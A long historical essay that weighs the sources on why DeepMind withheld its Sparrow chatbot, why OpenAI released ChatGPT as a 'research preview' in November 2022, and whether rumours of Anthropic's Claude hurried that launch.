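Sebastian Mallaby provides the fullest support for reputation as a motive. His book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby said that Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back because it worried that hallucinations, the false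 statements that language models invent, would damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. Hassabis admitted to him that the public was far more tolerant of such errors than Google had assumed.

That account is second-hand and came more than three years later, but it makes Google look mistaken, and people seldom invent such stories about their own employer. Amodei's explanations of Anthropic's choice became more flattering over time, whereas Hassabis first talked about responsibility and later conceded a misjudgement.

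Some observers suspected that Google was protecting its search engine. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at search results. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* cites Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak on the fear that language models would take market share from Google and displace it as people's entry point to the internet. Hassabis rejected the suspicion in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), saying that fear was not the reason and "it's about being responsible".

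His denial isn't conclusive, since he had an obvious interest in making it. But the only evidence for the suspicion is Google's incentives. Nowak was describing what rival chatbots might do to Google, which is as much a reason to launch a competitor as to delay one. Reputation and revenue are also hard to separate here, because Google's search business depends on people trusting the results.

DeepMind's research culture helps explain why the lab had not arranged even a small outside test by November 2022, which the other motives do not explain. Hassabis had founded the lab to understand intelligence and use it for science. Its best-known recent success was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book, quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".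 The reviewer adds that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

Hassabis still held some of these views after ChatGPT succeeded. *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), an interview for the Swiss newspaper NZZ, reports that the researcher in him was rather disappointed by how inelegant the solution was, because it came down to more data and computing power. He told Axios that generative AI was "the fashion", and that it lacked planning, reasoning and memory. DeepMind had built the language models Gopher and Chinchilla, but a lab that thought of chatbots this way was unlikely to hurry one to market.

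DeepMind most likely didn't release Sparrow in 2022 because it had built the chatbot for research, could see its faults, and had nobody pressing for a launch. If anyone had pressed, Google's concern for its reputation would probably have been an obstacle. Google may also have wanted to protect its search revenue, but this explanation has the least evidence.

### The private beta that never came

ChatGPT gave DeepMind a reason to reconsider releasing Sparrow. Hassabis told TIME, in an interview published on 12 January 2023, that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" some time that year. TIME reported that DeepMind was delaying the release to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and quoted Hassabis as saying, "It's right to be cautious on that front." Sparrow was already showing its sources in September 2022, so DeepMind presumably wanted it to do so more reliably.

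In the same interview, Hassabis urged competitors to be more careful. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, a reference to Facebook's old motto. But like Anthropic, DeepMind was more cautious about giving people access to its systems than about publishing its methods. In early 2022 it had published the research behind Chinchilla, which showed other labs how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. Its ethics board had discussed whether this might help less scrupulous firms. DeepMind went ahead partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". By January 2023 he was suggesting that the industry might soon have to stop publishing so openly.

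Hassabis remained vague about dates. In Fulterer's interview, which appeared on 6 February, he said DeepMind was still deciding what its product had to be able to do before release, and might start with a beta version. He thought errors mattered little in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but asked how many errors people would accept from one that gave medical advice. By then he was also hinting at a chatbot that would draw on Google's huge store of organised information, and Fulterer described the project as Google's answer to ChatGPT. It is unclear whether they were still talking about Sparrow.

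Press reports made the plan sound firmer than it was. The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* opened by saying that DeepMind was considering releasing a rival to ChatGPT that year, and mentioned only further down that this might be a private beta. On 2 March, Axios wrote that Sparrow's wider release would come some time in 2023. It cited Hassabis's comments to TIME, but he had said only that DeepMind was considering it.

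In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Patel linked the merger to ChatGPT's sudden popularity and a renewed threat from Microsoft in search. The unit's main task became building Gemini, a new family of models for Google's products.

Hassabis ran this work through what DeepMind called a strike team, an idea he had brought from his earlier career in video games. According to TBPN Digest, managers decide when to pause open-ended research and move everyone onto one shared codebase with a defined goal. DeepMind had used this method for AlphaFold and for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, while Google Brain had nothing similar.

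The mood had also changed. Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. TBPN Digest dates a version of the remark to the week ChatGPT went viral, while the LessWrong review dates it to five months later, which would be around the time of the merger. The later date fits better with the interviews from early 2023, in which Hassabis sounded surprised by ChatGPT's popularity but not alarmed.

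DeepMind was considering a private beta in January 2023, but in April it merged with Google Brain, and the combined unit concentrated on Gemini. These events are well documented. It is a strong inference that the merger ended Sparrow, because a team that had moved everyone onto one codebase had little use for a second chatbot built on a 2022 model. *Book Review*, an article about Mallaby's book in the newsletter AI Book Review, comes closest to saying so directly, stating that early responses to ChatGPT "such as Sparrow and Bard were shelved or off-target". Since Google did launch Bard, "shelved" presumably refers to Sparrow. DeepMind could also have dropped the beta before the merger, if it had already decided to put its effort into a Google product.

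### What Hassabis said later

Hassabis has continued to defend gradual release. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on an interview he gave when Gemini was about a year old, says he favours having people attack a system first, then opening a closed beta, and only then releasing it to the public. Sparrow had completed the first step but never reached a closed beta.

In 2025 Demis Hassabis told the Guardian that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold. The remark is consistent with his warnings in January 2023 and his evident preference for science over chatbots. But he made it when Google was competing hard with OpenAI, and he was talking about what the whole field should have done. It doesn't establish that he held Sparrow back in 2022 to slow anyone else down. DeepMind didn't cite fear of a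 race as a reason in any statement from that year, which is the clearest difference between its account and Anthropic's.

He did come to speak repeatedly about the AI race. He told Axios (2025) that the more AI development turned into a race, the harder it would be to keep the technology safe. At an event at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and called for regulation that could keep up with them. He told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, because competition, now including China, made it so hard for one company to slow down alone.

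In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff he wanted time to focus on "the big picture". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, his co-author on the Sparrow paper, would run the unit and report to Pichai. Dean, who had told Google's employees in 2022 to be more conservative than a startup, was leaving to start his own company. Axios described the company as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

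## Why did OpenAI launch ChatGPT as a "research preview"?

OpenAI nearly held ChatGPT back as well. In the autumn of 2022 the company put the chatbot aside to work on more specialised tools, and it changed course only about two weeks before the launch. The people involved agree that they did not expect a hit, but they give different reasons for going ahead. Some of those reasons, like Anthropic's for holding back, became public only years later.

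### How OpenAI came to shelve the chatbot

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI model from December 2021 that could search the internet and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team borrowed WebGPT's conversational interface and attached it to GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. To teach the model to hold a conversation, OpenAI had people write dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. It rewrote the InstructGPT examples as dialogue, mixed them with the new ones, and then applied RLHF as it had for InstructGPT.

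ChatGPT could do little that OpenAI's other models could not. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that standard benchmarks showed no great difference in technical ability between them. ChatGPT was easier to use because it was better at inferring what people wanted, and they could refine a request by replying. Leike pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models through the API for almost a year.

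Early testers of the chatbot were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people were unsure what to talk to it about (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. Brockman gave Forbes a similar account in February 2023, saying that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Forbes reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of the specialised versions. They reversed the decision in November, after those versions had failed to catch on inside the company and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting enormous interest.

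OpenAI's staff also had access to GPT-3.5's much better successor, GPT-4. It had finished training in about August 2022, as Brockman recalled in 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-4 answered almost any question sensibly and got the top mark on a school biology exam. Brockman said that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the old one and can't imagine anyone wanting it.

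When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was itself withholding GPT-4, a more capable model than the public had seen. It did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

### The reversal in November

The team had several reasons to wait. Launching with GPT-4 would have given people a better chatbot, and some staff wanted something more polished after watching other companies' chatbots fail. That same month, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, because it made up research. OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in the year, and hardly anyone noticed.

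Schulman wanted to release it anyway. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers on the project, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly, and some colleagues feared that a competitor would launch first. Schulman had already argued against narrowing ChatGPT to a tool for meetings, writing or coding. In mid-November, he set the launch for November 30, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans.

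Nick Turley, who became ChatGPT's head of product, recalled that the team planned to release the chatbot, go home for the winter holiday, and come back to see what people wanted from an AI assistant. He said he would never have chosen that week if he had known how big the launch would be.

Brockman told Kahn that testers had not embraced ChatGPT, but only weeks later Schulman and Fedus told Heaven that testers had liked it and that this had given the team confidence. Figures that came out afterwards help explain the disagreement. The Verge describes a test group of about 50 friends and family, and Fedus recalled about 10% of them, or around five people, using ChatGPT every day. Two of these, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman described about 200 testers, probably a separate group, whom OpenAI had to pay. Researchers who knew the few enthusiasts would have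 been encouraged, even though an executive looking at the totals would have seen mostly indifferent testers. In 2026, Brockman conceded that anyone "close to the details" could have seen signs of demand.

Brockman's explanation has changed more than anyone else's. In January 2023 he presented the release as a last resort after the expert chatbots had failed, and said he had not known whether it would work. In 2026 he said OpenAI had launched ChatGPT to practise running a chatbot for large numbers of people before GPT-4 arrived, because it knew GPT-4 would be important.

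The rehearsal does not appear in the accounts from early 2023. That is weak evidence against it, because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4 and Brockman had a good reason not to discuss GPT-4. Both explanations could also be true, since OpenAI's other plans had failed and it might have welcomed the chance to use a chatbot it had already built as a rehearsal. But the rehearsal explanation makes the launch look better planned, and Brockman gave it more than three years afterward. The earlier explanation is more reliable on the mood inside OpenAI, partly because it was less flattering.

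Some people suspected a financial motive. OpenAI was raising money that autumn, and Kahn saw documents projecting revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, excluding employee stock options. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI said the timing of the launch was coincidental. Its staff's low user forecasts partly support that, because a free chatbot with a few tens of thousands of users would not have transformed the company's finances. But a good demonstration could have impressed investors even without a large audience.

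The best-supported explanation is that Altman and Schulman believed in releasing AI early, the specialised chatbots had not worked out, and a launch seemed to need little extra work because much of ChatGPT already existed. Hardly anyone thought it would have large consequences.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI also had a policy of releasing systems before they were finished, which it called iterative deployment. The launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in this policy, and the researchers who spoke to Heaven three months later defended the policy at greater length.

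They argued that testing could not reveal every problem. Leike said it was "very hard to foresee everything" that would happen once a system reached the real world. In the launch post, OpenAI asked users to report problems it did not already know about, and said it was particularly interested in harmful answers that might come up when nobody was trying to provoke them. People could send feedback from within ChatGPT and enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits.

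OpenAI could act on users' feedback because ChatGPT ran on its own servers, where the company could change it for everybody at once. It promised regular updates. Many of the worst outputs came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI added these to its training and testing data. It also used one chatbot to generate attacks on another and trained ChatGPT on the attacks that succeeded.

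OpenAI also assumed that it was better to make mistakes early, with weaker systems. In the launch post, it wrote that lessons from earlier releases, including GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that it hoped to apply new lessons to more capable models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the stakes had risen a great deal in six months but were still lower than they might be a year later. Altman argued more broadly in a February 2023 essay that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt.

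The first three months gave this policy mixed support. Agarwal said OpenAI had not completely missed the jailbreaks, and Leike said the company had known about jailbreaking before the release. OpenAI also already knew about the biases. Public use mainly made known problems urgent and showed OpenAI which ones people ran into. But at least one problem was a surprise. Schulman had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's political views, and tests with a few hundred friends and paid testers had evidently not made this clear to him. He thought OpenAI could have reduced the problem by collecting its training data differently.

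A public release also has effects that a company can't reverse. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off, whereas it couldn't have withdrawn GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. But switching ChatGPT off would not have undone harm to people who had already relied on a false answer, and competitors would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot. Anthropic later said it had held Claude back to avoid this kind of effect on competitors. The researchers' defence, that laboratory tests miss real misuse, is a good answer to someone who wanted longer testing, but it does not address the worry about competitors. The release could have produced very valuable feedback and still started a race.

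A larger closed test might have been a compromise, exposing ChatGPT to many more people than OpenAI's early testers while revealing less to rivals than a public launch. But invited users are less likely than the general public to be hostile or careless, and OpenAI's small tests had given it a badly misleading impression of demand. It is hard to say how much better a test with, say, 10,000 people would have been than those small tests.

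By the time it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had changed what it meant by releasing a system in steps. In 2019, it had released GPT-2 as a series of larger and larger versions of the same model. With ChatGPT, it expanded access in a single day from a few hundred testers to anyone who signed up. Each new model was now a step, and the public took over some of the work that OpenAI had given to selected partners in 2019.

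### What the label meant

OpenAI had already used the term "research preview" in 2022 for DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI first gave a limited number of users access to that preview, then admitted more from a waiting list. ChatGPT had no waiting list, so its research preview was much more open.

OpenAI did not define "research preview" in its launch post. It used the phrase only once, to say that ChatGPT would be free during the preview, which implied that it might charge later. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research release", and Altman announced it on Twitter as an "early demo" with many limitations.

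OpenAI had some basis for calling it research. Kahn reports that the company first thought of a chatbot as a way to improve its language models, because a conversation gives a model constant feedback on its performance. OpenAI also asked users to help it find faults, and listed many itself. ChatGPT could answer the same question differently if the user rephrased it. It tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. It was too wordy, partly because the people who rated its answers preferred longer ones. It also sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias.

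The most serious warning was that ChatGPT could write plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth against which to check answers. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Training it to copy human answers could mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the person writing the example knows. If that person confidently states a fact the model has not learned, the model may learn to sound confident about things it does not know.

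The label discouraged OpenAI's staff from treating the launch as a major event. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 Atlantic article, says that OpenAI told staff not to frame it as a product launch. Some of them were nervous that the company was rushing out something unfinished. Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the chatbot. The instruction fits Fedus's statement to Heaven that the team did not want to oversell a small technical advance. It also fits a wish to move quickly without much internal argument, and it is unclear from the summary which mattered more.

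The label seems to have affected how OpenAI judged the risk. Agarwal said that the testers had found some unwanted outputs, but that "as a research preview" the risk "felt fine". Her other reason was that GPT-3.5 produced the same outputs. Because the label doesn't change the answers themselves, it can reduce harm only by making people more careful or by keeping the number of users small.

Lower expectations also protected OpenAI's reputation. In December 2022, Google's executives worried that errors would hurt their company more than they would hurt OpenAI. The following March, Agarwal said a single factual mistake had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because they were offering search engines, and people wanted different things from a search engine than from a "playful chatbot". Google could have called its own chatbot a preview, but it would have had more trouble persuading people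 to judge it as one.

The label's effect on legal liability is less clear. None of the researchers who spoke to Heaven or The Verge mentioned liability as a reason for the label. A prominent warning might help a company argue that users knew the risks, but calling a service a preview does not by itself remove the company's responsibility for harm.

OpenAI soon began to treat ChatGPT as a business. It introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, and in March Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT was "a product now".

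### Safety work before the launch

OpenAI's safety work on ChatGPT began in training, when people ranked its answers and favoured those that were truthful and did not claim abilities the model lacked. Agarwal said the model learned from their preferences to refuse many requests. OpenAI also ran a separate filter that warned users about certain kinds of unsafe content or blocked it. In the launch post, OpenAI admitted that the filter would miss some harmful material and block some harmless material.

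The company then red-teamed the model, which means having people attack a system to find out how it fails. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did the same. Trusted users with early access sent in feedback. Much of this was apparently rushed. Kim told The Verge that when Schulman set the date, the team had built most of the system but had not tested its security vulnerabilities, so red-teaming took up much of the remaining two weeks.

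Leike's "everybody" was probably an exaggeration. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published an investigation of OpenAI in The Atlantic, based on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. They write that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened (quoted in Willison, 2023). Some of these people may have helped to test the model without knowing when it would come out. Even so, their report suggests that OpenAI did not ask all of its safety staff whether ChatGPT was ready.

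OpenAI judged ChatGPT's safety against that of existing models rather than a fixed standard. Schulman told Heaven that the biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up. But InstructGPT and other large language models were already available, so the team decided that ChatGPT would be "good to go" if it was more factual and safer than those models. In the team's "limited evaluations", it was a bit better on both counts.

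The launch post made a stronger claim, crediting RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but gave no figures. The two statements may refer to different comparisons, since RLHF could have made ChatGPT much better than the original GPT-3.5 but only slightly better than InstructGPT. DeepMind, by contrast, had reported how often people could trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, and which rules it followed no better after training. Outsiders could therefore judge Sparrow's safety better than ChatGPT's, even though only ChatGPT was open to the public.

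OpenAI's standard has a reasonable argument behind it. If people can already get a harmful answer from one model, a second model that gives it less often adds little danger, and may even reduce the danger if people switch. Agarwal applied this reasoning when she said OpenAI did not see ChatGPT as "a completely new risk".

The argument works for each answer, but the total harm also depends on how many people are asking and who they are. If ChatGPT produced harmful answers half as often as GPT-3.5 did through the API, but received a hundred times as many questions, it would produce fifty times as many harmful answers. The team knew that the new interface was easier to use, since that was its main improvement, but they did not expect so many people to try it.

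### How wrong the forecasts were

Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack messaging service in which most people predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Someone there suggested a million, and others replied that this was wildly optimistic. The accounts may describe two separate polls, or the person who suggested a million may not have placed a bet.

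ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, ten times the highest bet and at least twenty times what most people in the Slack poll had predicted. Within hours of the launch, users in Japan had overloaded the servers while the researchers slept. Brockman recalled that the login system became a major bottleneck, and that engineers had to rush more efficient software from the research side into the public service. "Low-key research preview" became a running joke at OpenAI, and employees printed it on laptop stickers.

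Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected about a tenth of the hype. The server failures suggest that OpenAI's low forecasts were sincere, since a company that expected a million users in a week would have prepared more servers. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what they had predicted. OpenAI therefore probably didn't launch ChatGPT to cause the frenzy that followed.

Brockman attributed the mistake to everyone at OpenAI comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The public had nothing like GPT-4 to compare it with, and few people outside the industry had used the earlier models. Fedus also knew how many general-purpose chatbots had failed. The researchers had evidence about what the model could do and how previous products had fared, but almost none about how the public would react to a good model with a simple interface.

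These forecasts also weaken OpenAI's internal safety case. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand is minor with 10,000 users but serious with many millions. Agarwal acknowledged that known issues had "become critical" because of ChatGPT's popularity. The launch post set no limit on the number of users, but overloaded servers ended up limiting it by accident.

### What the board knew

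The board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, a director when ChatGPT came out, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had not known about the launch in advance and had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Altman and Brockman were also directors, so she must have meant the others. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying, and gave the launch as one example. She had voted to dismiss him in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned.

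OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on this, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Bret Taylor, who had become board chair, told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner continued "to revisit these issues". He said an independent review had concluded that the previous board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The newsletter Transformer observed that none of this rebutted what Toner had said. Taylor addressed why the board had dismissed Altman, not Toner's factual claim about what the board knew in November 2022. Altman said later that week that he disagreed with her recollection of events, but she did not withdraw her claim.

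Toner repeated the claim under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The court played a video of her testimony on 6 May 2026. She said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

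Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported her, testifying that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis said this was the first concern she had raised internally about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) presents her remark as a sign of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release, but if the directors did not know about the launch beforehand, they must have complained afterwards.

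Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Toner may also be biased, because she had fallen out with Altman. But their accounts agree even though they had different connections to the dispute, and Toner had made hers public two years before the trial. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Musk lost the case when an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not show that the directors were wrong about ChatGPT.

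Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before the launch, perhaps because he expected a minor preview of technology that OpenAI was already selling and didn't think it worth the board's attention. But the directors were the only people with formal authority over him, and because they found out when everyone else did, they had no chance to disagree with that forecast or ask what would happen if it was wrong.

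## Did word of Claude push OpenAI to launch?

Anthropic says it held Claude back partly to avoid starting a race. In June 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. If that is right, Claude helped to start a race even though Anthropic had not released it.

People who say word of Claude pushed OpenAI to launch can mean that OpenAI's staff knew about Claude before 30 November 2022, that this knowledge made OpenAI launch sooner, or that it influenced what OpenAI built. Each claim needs its own evidence, because OpenAI could have heard about Claude without reacting, or could have launched sooner without changing its chatbot's design.

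### What OpenAI knew about Claude

The Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) says rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. It relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. It does not say where the rumours came from or whether anyone at OpenAI had tried Claude or seen a demonstration.

A similar story appeared in March 2023, in an online discussion of Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. One reader praised the company for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Another asked whether Claude's capabilities hadn't leaked to OpenAI employees, which would make it unclear whether holding back had done much to prevent a race. The second commenter gave no source, so the remark is hearsay, but it shows that the story existed within four months of ChatGPT's launch and was not invented in 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares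 to the public.

By November 2022, OpenAI's researchers could tell from published papers, without a leak, that Anthropic was building an assistant. Anthropic's papers of December 2021 and April 2022 had both described one, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper borrowed a definition from the first.

The rumour probably included something that wasn't in Anthropic's papers, perhaps that the chatbot had become very good or that Anthropic was about to release it. Or OpenAI's executives may have paid little attention to the papers. If the rumour was about a coming release, it was probably wrong, because Anthropic says it had chosen to wait. OpenAI would then have been trying to beat a launch that Anthropic was not planning.

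### Did the rumour bring the launch forward?

According to the four people cited in Daily Sabah, OpenAI had considered launching a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023. The rumours "galvanized" Altman, who told staff to produce one as fast as possible. One of the four remembered the sudden order as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

This account came out more than three years after the launch, but much of it matches a New York Times column by Kevin Roose from 3 February 2023, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprinted in full. Roose wrote that an executive told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot in two weeks, and that this confused some of them because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots first,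 and thought that feedback on an older model would help improve the new one. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the instruction, so staff were told on about 17 November.

Roose also relied on anonymous sources, three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings. Some of them may have spoken to Reuters as well, so the two reports may be less independent than they look. But Roose wrote only two months after the launch, when memories were fresh. His column is good evidence that OpenAI changed its plans suddenly, partly because it feared competitors.

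Roose does not name the competitors in his column. He mentions Anthropic only near the end, as a company in talks to raise $300 million, and does not connect it with OpenAI's decision. His sources may not have named Anthropic, or he may have had a reason to leave it out. The early evidence for a competitive motive is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic was the competitor.

Fedus and Kim, who spoke to The Verge by name, said colleagues feared that a competitor would launch first, but The Verge did not identify the competitor either. Briefly's summary of The Atlantic's article for ChatGPT's third anniversary also says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor. Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) links that anniversary coverage to Charlie Warzel, who had investigated OpenAI for The Atlantic in 2023, so the article may draw on his earlier reporting rather than add a new witness.

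OpenAI had other rivals to worry about in 2022. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes text messages from that year about Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, between Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, a senior executive. The messages became public as evidence in Musk's lawsuit before the 2026 trial. Murati wanted OpenAI to offer its technology to more developers, partly to keep its lead. But she objected to getting something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" just because they had heard that Stability was about to release a similar model. She wrote that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

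Murati wrote her message at the time and not for publication, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI's leaders thought than most later recollections, although it isn't about ChatGPT or Anthropic. It shows that a rumour about a rival could start talk of a two-week release, and that at least one executive disliked the idea. This makes the Anthropic story more believable, but it also shows that Anthropic wasn't the only company whose plans worried OpenAI.

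Altman had personal reasons to pay close attention to Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal report in To Vima (2026) describes years of quarrels before Amodei left OpenAI. When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would report only to the board and could not work with Brockman. The report gives a motive for wanting to beat Anthropic but does not describe the decision to launch ChatGPT.

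Other explanations for the launch don't involve Anthropic. Brockman gave two, that the specialised chatbots had failed and that OpenAI wanted practice before GPT-4. According to Heath, Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion, although a free chatbot was an odd way to raise revenue quickly.

These accounts explain why OpenAI was willing to release a chatbot better than they explain why it had to be ready in two weeks. The specialised versions had disappointed people over several months, and a rehearsal for GPT-4 could have waited until January. A rumour that a rival was about to launch would explain the hurry, but so would a wish to release something before the holidays, or impatience from Altman and Schulman, who both believed in releasing AI early.

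Accounts also differ on who made the decision. The Verge reported that Schulman had the deciding vote and chose the date, whereas Reuters reported that Altman gave the order. Altman could have demanded a chatbot quickly and left Schulman to decide whether his was good enough. Even so, Reuters' sources may have simplified a decision that involved several people with different motives. *Inside the chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reported that many employees did not notice the launch. With information spreading so unevenly in the company, people could honestly remember different reasons for the launch.

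Neither Altman nor Schulman appears to have publicly confirmed or denied that a rumour about Anthropic set ChatGPT's launch date. OpenAI declined to comment for Roose's column, and Schulman did not respond to Reuters. In the trial testimony about the release that Robertson and colleagues reported, Toner and Zilis discussed Altman's failure to tell the board, not his reasons for launching.

Schulman would be an especially useful witness because he has worked with both the people who hurried to launch and the people who chose to wait. He led the training that turned the underlying model into ChatGPT, then left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*.

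### Did Claude influence what OpenAI built?

The commenter who raised the leak in March 2023 also suggested that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone saw or heard about a demo of Claude and was very impressed. The commenter called this a best guess but gave it a probability of only about 30%, since many other explanations were possible.

OpenAI's earlier work on dialogue makes it even less likely that word of Claude prompted the launch. ChatGPT's conversational interface came from WebGPT, which was older than the first Claude, and OpenAI had been training models with human feedback since before Anthropic existed. Schulman told Manke in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and family had tested the chat model before the launch. They "basically liked it", he said, but nobody raved about it.

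Reuters' own sources support this. They told Daily Sabah that some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" when the rumours arrived, while Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Heath quotes a draft chapter of an unpublished book by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which says Altman privately demonstrated a forthcoming ChatGPT powered by GPT-4 at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022. The draft must be using the name in hindsight, because a speaker on OpenAI's own podcast recalled that the company settled on "ChatGPT" roughly the night before the launch. Until then, the planned name was "Chat with GPT-3.5".

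Two weeks was also too short to design and train a new kind of chatbot, and Roose described OpenAI as dusting off and updating one it already had. The rumour about Anthropic may still have influenced which model OpenAI released on 30 November, since an order to launch at once ruled out waiting for GPT-4.

An earlier leak is harder to rule out. If someone at OpenAI saw Claude in the summer of 2022, that might have encouraged Schulman's team to keep working on a general chatbot when others wanted specialised ones. But nobody who worked on ChatGPT has described seeing it then. The documented influence came through Anthropic's published papers, which OpenAI's researchers cited.

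### How a half-kept secret can hasten a release

Employees who change jobs take what they know with them. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, gives an example from before ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who later helped lead the work on Sparrow, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for the benefits of making language models larger. OpenAI's success with GPT-3 the next year helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

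Amodei, his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues had left OpenAI within weeks of each other, so many people at the two companies had recently worked together. Leike also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, shortly before Schulman did. By February 2025, Schulman was leaving for Murati's new company (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). These later moves came too late to explain a rumour in 2022, but they show how small this group of people was.

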